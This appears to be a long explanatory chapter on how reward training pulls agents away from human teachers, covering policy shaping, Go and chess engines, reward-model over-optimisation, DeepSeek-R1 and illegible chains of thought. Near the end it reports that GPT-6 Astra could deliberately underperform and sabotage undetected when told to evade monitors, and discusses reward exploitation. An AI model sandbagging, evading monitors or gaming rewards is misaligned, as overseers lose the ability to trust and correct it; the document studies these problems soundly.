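Suppose there are two actions, "right" and "down", the consistency is 0.9, and the teacher has approved "right" twice and said nothing about "down". The formula gives 0.9² = 0.81 for "right" and 0.1² = 0.01 for "down". Dividing 0.81 by their sum, 0.82, gives "right" a probability of 0.988.

The agent also has a policy from its own experience, in which each action's probability is the probability that it has the highest Q-value. The algorithm multiplies the two policies and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. If experience gives "right" a probability of only 0.001, the products are 0.000988 for "right" and 0.0122 for "down", and "right" ends up with a probability of about 0.075. The teacher's two approvals multiply the odds of "right" by 81, but the agent's experience had set those odds at 1 to 999.

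| Probability of "right" from experience | After two net approvals | After four net approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.9998 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.985 |
| 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.87 |
| 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.40 |

Each further net approval multiplies the odds by 9, so a teacher who keeps commenting can catch up for a while. Once the teacher stops, the feedback policy stays the same while the agent becomes increasingly certain that "down" is worth two points more. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may converge to its own optimal policy much sooner than it learns the human's.

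Their experiments could not show this drift. The simulated teacher knew the optimal action in every state of two small games, Pac-Man and Frogger, though the simulation sometimes flipped or withheld its labels. Where several actions tied for best, the researchers subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one of them, so that each state had a single optimal action. The teacher's preferred action therefore always had the highest return, so there was no return gap to cause drift.

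Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the method with 26 volunteers, who judged recorded games of Pac-Man. Their critique raised the average score over 1,000 games of learning from 426 to 462 on one board and from 354 to 413 on another. The researchers compared scores during learning because Q-learning always eventually found an optimal policy on these boards, with or without a teacher. Agents scored higher with the volunteers' critique than with a simulated teacher's (444 and 372), possibly because the simulated teacher marked as wrong every way of winning except the one it had.

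Cederborg and colleagues changed two details that affect how long a teacher's influence lasts. They calculated the probability that each action is good separately, as C^Δ/(C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), which gives an action without any labels a probability of 0.5. Approval alone can then at most double the odds of "right" against an unlabelled "down". In the example above, "right" would have a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.075, so a teacher who wants the agent to take the long route has to label "down" as bad.

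The other change works in the teacher's favor. Their agent chose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), with τ fixed at 1.5, so more experience makes its Q-values more accurate but doesn't turn a small gap between them into near-certainty. A two-point gap gives odds of about 3.8 to 1 in favor of "down", however long the agent trains. Two net approvals of "right" and two net disapprovals of "down", at a consistency of 0.9, give odds of 81 to 1 in favor of "right", so the combined policy would keep choosing "right" about 96% of the time. In Griffith and colleagues' version, the teacher's influence would fade because the agent's confidence grows without limit, whereas a fixed τ limits how strongly the agent can favor the action with the higher Q-value.

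### Rules that phase out the teacher

Other algorithms reduce the teacher's influence on a schedule. Griffith and colleagues compared Policy Shaping with three older methods that weight human feedback separately for each action in each state. The weight rose by 1 with each comment and fell by 0.001 at each step without one, so a single comment lost all its influence within 1,000 steps, which would be about 83 episodes of Radiation World at 12 steps per episode. In a larger version of Frogger, with 50,000 training episodes, these methods had almost no effect on learning because the weights faded long before the agent learned the game.

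In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) set the weight on human feedback to decline over the expected length of training. In their Pac-Man experiments, the weight started at 1 and fell by 1/30,000 after each episode, because ordinary Q-learning needed roughly 30,000 episodes to converge. The teacher's influence therefore reached zero around the time the agent was expected to manage without it.

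Designers can also gradually reduce the influence of demonstrations. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate a demonstrator by penalising differences between its actions and the demonstrator's. An agent can learn from this penalty and the reward at the same time, with a weight that shifts emphasis from one to the other. If the weight on imitation shrinks by 5% per update, less than 8% of it is left after 50 updates. Some designers keep the penalty throughout training so that it continues to pull the policy toward the demonstrated actions.

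Ashvin Nair and colleagues (2018) introduced a more selective rule, the Q-filter, for training simulated robot arms to handle objects. The algorithm estimates the Q-values of each demonstrated action and of the action the current policy would take in the same state. It applies the imitation penalty only if the demonstrated action has the higher estimate.

In Radiation World, the filter would at first keep a demonstration of the long route. Before the agent knows the short route, it might estimate "down" at 60 and "right" at 100, so the penalty would push it toward "right". Once the estimate for "down" reached 102 and the policy began to prefer it, the filter would drop the demonstration on that square. It could keep the demonstrated steps from the injured man to the exit for longer, since any other move there would score worse. The filter keeps only the demonstrations that agree with the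 reward, and it removes the teacher's preference as soon as the agent has learned that following it lowers the score by two points.

An agent's confidence can also determine when it consults its teacher. Srivastava and colleagues used an algorithm called Feedback Arbitration in three of the four teaching methods they compared. The algorithm stores the teacher's advice in a queue and removes it when it expires. A neural network estimates the Q-values, and the algorithm measures confidence by comparing the smallest prediction error in the current state with the largest error so far. The agent follows the queued advice when confidence is low. Otherwise, it mostly takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value and sometimes explores at random.

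Consulting the teacher less as the agent's confidence score rises makes sense if the teacher's job is to fill gaps in the agent's knowledge. But the score measures how well the network predicts reward, and an agent can correctly predict that the short route is worth 102 while being wrong about what the teacher wants. As its predictions improve, it therefore also consults the teacher less on squares where the two disagree. Srivastava and colleagues note that confidence was low in their experiments, so their participants dealt with agents that were still consulting them.

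### Drift and forgetting

Training itself can also make an agent lose a demonstrated skill. In *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2020) aimed to switch from copying demonstrations to learning from reward without losing performance. They note that it is unclear how best to update a policy cloned from demonstrations, because the two kinds of training optimise different objectives.

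The danger is easiest to see in an actor-critic system, which has one network for the policy and another, the critic, for estimating Q-values. Cloning trains only the policy. If reward training then starts with an untrained critic, the critic's early estimates are close to random and can push the policy away from good demonstrated actions. In Radiation World, an agent that had copied the long route might start walking into walls because the critic overestimates the Q-value of "up", and its return would fall well below 100.

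Forgetting occurs when an agent loses the demonstrated behaviour through bad updates. It leaves the agent worse by both the teacher's measure and the researcher's, whereas reward-driven drift raises the return. The difference shows on a learning curve, although a short dip followed by a recovery may involve both, with the agent first forgetting the demonstrated behaviour and then relearning the task mainly from the reward.

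Goecks and colleagues trained both networks on the demonstrations before the agent acted on its own. Afterwards, they drew a quarter of each training batch from the demonstrations and the rest from the agent's experience. They report that the switch caused no loss of performance and that the imitation penalty helped keep learning stable.

Training the critic first helps with forgetting but doesn't prevent drift. A perfectly accurate critic would value "right" at 100 and "down" at 102, and would steer the policy towards the short route more reliably than a noisy critic would. A cloned policy can also go wrong before any reward training begins, because small copying errors take it into states the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. Goecks and colleagues call this "distributional drift", but the reward doesn't cause it.

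### Training that stops before convergence

No real agent can try every action infinitely often, so none reaches the limit that the convergence theorem describes. A teacher's influence might therefore outlast any practical amount of training. In the example where "down" overtook "right" on the fifty-first try, an agent that picks one of four moves at random on a tenth of its steps would try "down" on the first square about once in 40 episodes. It would need about 2,040 episodes to reach fifty-one tries, even if it already knew the rest of the short route.

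People don't teach for that long. Yu and colleagues report that one run of their small Pac-Man game, on a five-by-five grid, took 1.5 hours on average, and a run on a larger standard board took about 11 times as long. A teacher who can end the session at will, as Krening's participants could, might well see the agent only while it still obeys. Bayesian Q-learning, which Griffith and colleagues describe as prone to exploring too little and converging too quickly, makes an early halt even more likely. An agent that stops exploring while still on the long route will stay on it.

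Outside small grids, even unlimited training may not erase the teacher's early influence. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires a table with a separate entry for each action in each state, and Watkins showed that Q-learning may not converge correctly when its estimates are stored in other ways. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so training may settle on a policy near the initial one. Language models often stay close to their starting point after reward training.

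The objection is correct about many real systems, so drift doesn't always happen, but the teacher still has little control over it. Whether the long route survives depends on how often the agent explores, how large the return gap is and when training ends. When returns vary by chance, the number of trials needed to tell two actions apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the trials. The more reward the agent loses by following a preference, the sooner that preference will tend to disappear, however much it matters to the teacher.

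The timing matters most for an agent that keeps learning after the lessons end. For example, the buyer of a robot housekeeper would stop teaching it once it folded clothes properly, but over thousands of later repetitions the robot could discover a way to fold that scores better. The manufacturer could preserve the buyer's method by switching off learning when the lessons end, but the robot would also stop improving at everything else.

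## How reward-trained play differs from human play in games

Go and chess are better than Radiation World for studying how far a reward-trained policy can depart from human behaviour. Radiation World is too simple to show this, while programs play Go and chess far better than people do, and people have recorded huge numbers of their games. Researchers can use these records to measure a program's move-matching accuracy, which is the share of positions in which it picks the move that the person played.

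A program that often fails to match people isn't necessarily alien. The player may simply have blundered, and might recognise the better move on seeing it. When a policy does look alien, there are at least four possible causes:

- The reward function leaves out something people care about, such as distance from the radiation leak.
- The agent searches further ahead than people can.
- Several options are equally good, and the agent settles on one that people rarely choose.
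- The agent exploits a flaw in the game or in its scoring.

### Self-play and human games in Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. It started with random moves and learned only from games against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It chose each move with a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. A neural network guided the search by identifying promising moves and estimating who would win. The search usually found better moves than the network's first choice, so the network was trained to match the search's choices more closely. The improved network then guided the next search.

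The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games, and tested both kinds of network on professional games. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves. The self-play network predicted 49.0% after three days of training, and a larger one reached 51.3% after 40 days. But the self-play program was the stronger player, and was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

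Two professionals may play differently in the same position, so no program could predict every move. The human-trained network's 54.3% accuracy is therefore a fairer benchmark than 100%. The self-play networks scored only 5.3 and 3.0 points lower, although they had never seen a human game. The larger of the two was closer to professional play, but it also trained for longer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

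AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some human knowledge, including five joseki, which are standard corner sequences. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also use, but it later played a new variation more often. It was slow to learn ladders, long chases across the board that people learn as beginners. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

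These figures measure distance from human play, not drift, because AlphaGo Zero had no teacher to drift from. Its sister program AlphaGo Master would have been a better test of Krening's claim, since it started from human games and then trained by self-play, but the paper's table of prediction accuracies doesn't include it.

### Chess engines and the players they fail to match

Chess allows a finer comparison because its players have ratings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) sorted games from the website Lichess into nine bands by player rating, from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525. The paper excluded opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. Each band still had about 500,000 positions.

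The researchers tested three families of chess program. Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, relied on search and hand-written rules for evaluating positions, so it was not a reward-trained agent. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, which learned chess by the same kind of self-play as AlphaGo Zero. The researchers built the third, Maia, by training networks like Leela's on human games, with a separate model for each rating band and 12 million games per model.

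| Program | Training or design | Match with 1900-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching to depth 15 | Search and hand-written rules | 41.1% |
| Leela, 3200 version | Self-play for reward | 46.0% |
| Maia, 1900 version | Prediction of human moves | 52.9% |

Weakening an engine did not make it play like a weaker person. Every version of Stockfish, however shallow its search, matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones. Early versions of Leela played even less like humans, and the weakest in the researchers' table matched at most 26.3% of human moves. As with AlphaGo Zero, versions with more reward training chose more human-like moves, at least over the range the researchers tested.

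McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also measured how often the programs agreed with each other. The 3200 version of Leela chose the same move as the 1900 version of Maia, which models fairly strong players, in 63% of positions. The 1100 version of Maia, which models weak players, matched the 1900 version only slightly more often, in 65%. The comparison slightly favors the Maia models, because each one picks the likeliest move for its level and so smooths out differences between individual players.

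### Newer models of human play

Later programs predict human moves better. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate models with a single one for all skill levels. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The original Maia matched 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) 55.9%, and Maia-3 57.1%.

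Some of this improvement comes from information that an engine doesn't need. Apart from a few rules about castling and repeated positions, the best move in chess depends only on what is on the board. Human moves also depend on how the game got there, since people follow through on earlier plans. Monroe and colleagues found that their predictions improved substantially when the model was also given the previous seven positions. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that uses both the game's history and the players' clocks. It matched 55.23% of moves, whereas a version given only the position matched 47.61%. The paper compares the 55.23% with the 53.25% that Maia-2's developers reported, but those two figures come from different test data, so the 47.61% is the better baseline.

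Monroe and colleagues also used their network design in Leela, where it added more than 100 Elo points. They conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. The design does serve both goals, but they still trained one network to predict human moves and another to copy a strong engine. A single policy still has to choose between the human move and the winning move when they differ.

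Move-matching accuracy is a limited measure because it counts a routine recapture as much as the decision that most distinguishes a game. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training Maia-2 on particular players' games raised average accuracy by only 0.5%, and cautions against using accuracy to judge an agent's style.

### How much search explains

Search makes programs stronger. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. It is harder to show that search also makes programs' moves less human.

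McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding a tree search to Maia, a program meant to predict the move a person would play, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The depth of the search is unlikely to explain the drop, since the search consisted of only 10 passes and adding more made no further difference. A more plausible explanation is that even a little search makes the program look for a winning move instead of the one a person would play.

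Other results suggest that the right kind of search can make a model play more like a human. Allie searches longer when it predicts that a person would think longer, which raised its accuracy at predicting human moves slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports a larger gain among elite players. In this system, Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish evaluates each of them, and a small network uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's predictions. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was largest where Maia-3's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the player had avoided that move, which suggests that the players had seen the flaw too.

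The gains were tiny for players rated 2500 to 2800, but we can infer little from this about how much those players calculate, because at that level Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations only for slower games, about 6% of the data. The elite result also depends on his having removed bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, which had made up 76% to 98% of the data at 3000 and above. Any remaining players who secretly used an engine would also make Stockfish look like a good guide to human moves.

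### Equal options, missing preferences and flawed scores

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia and Leela both matched people's moves more often as the gap in quality between the best and second-best moves grew. Human moves are therefore harder to predict when the top two moves are close in quality. This doesn't explain why Leela matched people less often than Maia, because Maia's lead was about the same whether the gap was small or large.

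Near-ties between moves probably also contribute to disagreement between engines. Stockfish at depth 15 and the 3200 version of Leela chose the same move in only 47% of positions, although both are designed to win. Some of these disagreements must come from mistakes by one engine or the other, so the figure doesn't show how many were arbitrary choices between nearly equal moves. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequence may have been better than the professional one or just as good.

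Go and chess are much less useful for studying preferences missing from the reward, since people play to win and the programs are rewarded for winning. One possible exception in Go is the margin of victory. AlphaGo Zero's reward was the same for a win by half a point as for a win by 50, so when it was far ahead, many moves were almost equally good. A player who wanted to win by as much as possible would rank those moves differently. But neither the Go nor the chess comparison tests whether such preferences explain the moves that people and programs disagree about.

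These comparisons don't show programs exploiting a flawed score either. The rules of Go and chess define winning, so a policy that wins more often is better at the game. One possible flaw was a mismatch between the scoring rules AlphaGo Zero used in training and in matches. Silver and colleagues trained it under a rule that works even if the players stop before settling the boundaries of their territory, then scored its matches under standard Chinese rules. They do not report that it exploited the difference.

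The cars that stopped on the ramp in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation are a better example of exploitation than the 10-step route in Radiation World, because the researchers who wrote the traffic reward could see that the behaviour defeated its purpose. The reward in Radiation World leaves out a preference held by the teacher, who had no say in it. The researcher might be happy with the 10-step route, and only the teacher would object.

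### The case for leaving human play behind

The main argument for letting an agent depart from human behaviour is that it can become much stronger. Silver and colleagues warn that training on human data may limit how well an agent can perform. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, and 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master.

The match against Master is the more informative of the two, because Master used the same learning algorithm and kind of network but started from human games. Master also relied on some hand-designed features, though, so human data may not account for the whole difference. The human-trained network that lost within a day fairly represents what imitation alone achieves, but it had no chance to improve by reward.

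In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton extended the argument beyond games. The essay builds on Sutton's "bitter lesson", which The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises as the finding that systems which learn for themselves with a lot of computing power eventually beat those built on human intuition. Silver and Sutton want an agent's rewards to come from its experience of the environment rather than from human prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. A rater who fails to see the value of an unfamiliar strategy will mark it down, and the agent will learn to avoid it. At a 2025 forum in Heidelberg, Silver said that giving an AI human knowledge doesn't answer the question of how it can learn for itself, Physics World reported.

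The argument is strong when a person's objection is a prediction. A chess teacher who rejects a queen sacrifice expects it to lose, and the result of the game can prove the teacher wrong. The cautious teacher in Radiation World makes no such prediction, and more experience won't teach the agent a preference that its reward leaves out. Silver and Sutton's proposal therefore depends on someone choosing the right consequences to reward. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that no one yet knows how to give such agents goals that people would endorse.

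Playing strength also matters less when an agent has to work with people. Researchers deliberately kept agents for the negotiation game Diplomacy close to human play, and people who played the cooperative card game Hanabi with AI partners judged them on more than the score.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A policy that seems alien can become familiar if people learn from it. Chess analysts had already noticed some of AlphaZero's habits, such as often advancing pawns near the edges of the board. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found a similar tendency in Leela. When Leela and Maia recommended different moves, Leela was more likely than Maia to move a piece within the three columns on either side of the board.

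Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that people had not noticed. They treated each pattern of activity that accompanied a particular plan as a concept. They kept the concepts that another program could learn from examples and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then turned these concepts into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the correct answer.

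Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per stage | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
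| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

The grandmasters gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before they saw AlphaZero's analysis and 24 out of 52 afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which drew a Black pawn forward, and then brought it back to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king and let White later give up the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing the calculations. This player had solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept, but solved two of the four new ones.

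The improvement is encouraging, but the study is small and had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Because the correct answer was the move AlphaZero played, the grandmasters may also have become better at predicting its moves without learning the intended concept. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the grandmasters discussed the plans behind the moves in detail.

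The grandmasters did not pick up some of AlphaZero's ideas. One concept involved giving up material for space and more active pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one. In other cases, the grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The researchers suspect that the grandmasters did this because they trusted more familiar strategies.

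The participants were also some of the best players in the world, and they could see AlphaZero's calculations. The buyer of a robot housekeeper would not have that expertise and usually would not have a record of the alternatives the robot had considered. Explanations could still help a buyer who is baffled by how the robot folds clothes, but they would do little for one who understands its method and wants the clothes folded differently.

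## How reward training moves language models away from human-written text

Large language models first learn to write by imitating text that people wrote, and their developers then train them for reward. So, unlike AlphaGo Zero, they start from human behaviour and can drift away from it.

### From imitation to reward

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They usually then train it on demonstrations, such as questions paired with good answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning applied to language. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, its action is the next token, and the state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. The model normally receives one reward, when the response is complete.

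The reward can come from a reward model or from an automatic checker. A reward model is another neural network, which predicts how much people would like a response. A checker is a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on code the language model wrote.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Hired raters read pairs of summaries and chose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave the language models' summaries. They could collect new comparisons and train a new reward model between runs, but raters could not change the reward during a run.

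When an automatic checker grades the responses, people write the problems and the solutions or tests before training starts, and nobody has to read the responses. If the developer rewards only the final answer, the reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached it.

### Over-optimised summaries

The summarisation models had two groups of human teachers. Reddit users had written summaries of their own posts, which served as demonstrations, and raters judged summaries afterwards. At first, moving away from the Reddit users' summaries brought the policy closer to what the raters wanted. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with rater feedback to the users' own in 61% of comparisons. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained only on the demonstrations did worse.

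Stiennon and colleagues then varied how heavily they trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model, and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with the Reddit users' summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the raters' preference fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted, until higher scores went with summaries the raters judged worse.

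The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each policy had moved from the starting model. For each response the trained model writes, they take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that response is under the trained model than under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. One of the heavily trained policies had a KL divergence of 250. Spread over a summary of 48 tokens, the maximum length the researchers wanted, this makes a typical token about 180 times more likely than before reward training.

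The reward model was trained on a limited range of summaries and favoured long ones. When raters improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy trained hard enough against such a model can earn reward for summaries that the model wrongly scores highly.

This resembles Krening's claim that an agent conforms at first and later only maximises reward, but the return gap arises differently. In Radiation World, the reward function ranks the teacher's route second from the beginning. The reward model's scores mostly matched the raters' judgements of ordinary summaries, but were wrong for the unusual ones that heavy training produced.

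### Measuring the rise and fall

Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies, without the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

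The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's score set to zero, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d = α/β. At that point d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, so the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. By then, according to the formula, the policy is no better than before reward training, although the proxy rates it much higher.

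Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy score, because some of the optimisation would go into selecting responses whose errors happened to raise their proxy scores. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different form or that something else is wrong with the proxy, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from familiar responses.

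Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Pan and colleagues' experiments, in which larger networks exploited a bad reward in new ways, might have suggested that policy size would matter more.

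No person judged the responses in these experiments, so the curves show when one network's scores diverge from another's. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller test is the direct evidence that human judgements fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and fitted the formula to them using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the result depends on the number of comparisons.

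### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek removed the demonstrations altogether. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it directly for reward on mathematics, programming and logic problems (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, much as Silver and colleagues had argued about Go.

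The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for placing its reasoning between the required tags. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm calculated how many standard deviations each response's reward was above or below the group's average. If 4 of the 16 were correct and all had the right format, each correct response would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then made the whole of a correct response more likely, including any odd phrasing in it.

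As the model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its responses grew longer, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning, and its writing became hard to read.

The researchers began training the next model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational, human style. They also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. They tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, which had already learned from the same kind of examples. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it consistency declined steadily as training continued. With the reward, the model performed about the same in mathematics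 and slightly worse in coding.

The 7-billion-parameter test is good evidence of drift because it tracks one behaviour that the developers wanted and shows reward training gradually weakening it. It also suggests that the behaviour could be kept with little loss in performance. If English and mixed-language solutions were equally likely to be correct, they would earn the same original reward, and the language reward would favour English without reducing correctness. The small loss in coding suggests a small gap in return between the two, although one model is weak evidence for the size of that gap.

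Language mixing is a mild departure from human-written text, since bilingual people do it too. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that many of the switches made by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, resembled those of bilingual people. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to mathematics problems in Chinese, but only 0.6% of its answers to problems in English. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that denser switching had no significant effect on accuracy.

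DeepSeek's researchers also found that when they trained with a reward model that scored helpfulness, the reward went up while performance on programming problems went down. They therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

### Illegible reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. Developers read it for signs that the model is planning something harmful. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) note in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that other models increasingly read it too, to monitor the model or learn from it.

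Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters in their reasoning, but wrote their final answers in coherent prose. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. DeepSeek-V3, which R1 and R1-Zero descend from, almost never wrote illegible text, which suggests that reward training is the cause.

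A later replication weakens part of this result. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the R1 test with the same code but used Novita to host the model, whereas Jose had used Targon. In both runs, R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text.

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
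| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Novita version was both easier to read and more accurate, so Targon was probably running the model badly. Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He had also heard from others that the grader scored some reasoning too high when it was merely hard to follow.

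Bad hosting can't account for every case. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage from GPT-5's internal reasoning that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found during its own tests. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by a plan for the final code. Examples like this show that illegible reasoning occurs in OpenAI's models, but they don't show how often it occurs.

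### Do illegible passages help?

Jose removed the illegible passages and asked the models to answer from the legible parts alone. Accuracy dropped sharply, so the models seemed to be using the text that people couldn't read. But when he sampled many responses to the same questions, the less legible ones were not noticeably more or less accurate overall.

The two results are compatible. Deleting a passage shows what the model loses when nothing replaces it, while comparing whole responses compares illegible reasoning with the legible reasoning the model could have written instead. A model might depend on a garbled passage once it has written it, but have done just as well if it had written in plain English. The replication is consistent with this explanation. Of the 60 Targon responses with illegibility scores of 7 or more, 42 were wrong. On the questions where Targon's responses were this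 illegible on average, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

Jose thinks the garbled text may be a meaningless by-product of unstable training. Alternatively, it may contribute nothing to the reasoning but have often appeared in responses that earned reward, so training reinforced it along with the useful parts. He also argues that a model that could use text people can't follow would be worrying even if plain English worked equally well. But which explanation is right matters a lot to a developer who wants readable reasoning, because a by-product should be easy to remove.

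### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Readable reasoning can also leave out what a monitor needs to know. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The model's documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

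OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

The overview gives no cause for the decline, so it is weak evidence about reward training. Astra's design also differs from that of earlier models. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of their work without producing text. The experts who objected worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

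### What the reward permits

Sullivan and Koller ask how far reward training could move a model's language in principle. They consider a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the correct answer, the expected reward on that question is

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. The reward depends only on the total. A model can therefore replace readable reasoning with gibberish at no cost, provided that the gibberish leads to the right answer as often. Sullivan and Koller prove that training of this kind puts no upper limit on drift, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does, because it penalises the model for departing from them.

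They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the maximum reward, and suggest that developers may therefore be unable to keep reasoning monitorable without harming performance. The proof supports this less than it appears to, because of how they measure drift. Their KL divergence averages over the text that people would write, so it becomes large when a model almost never writes something that people often do.

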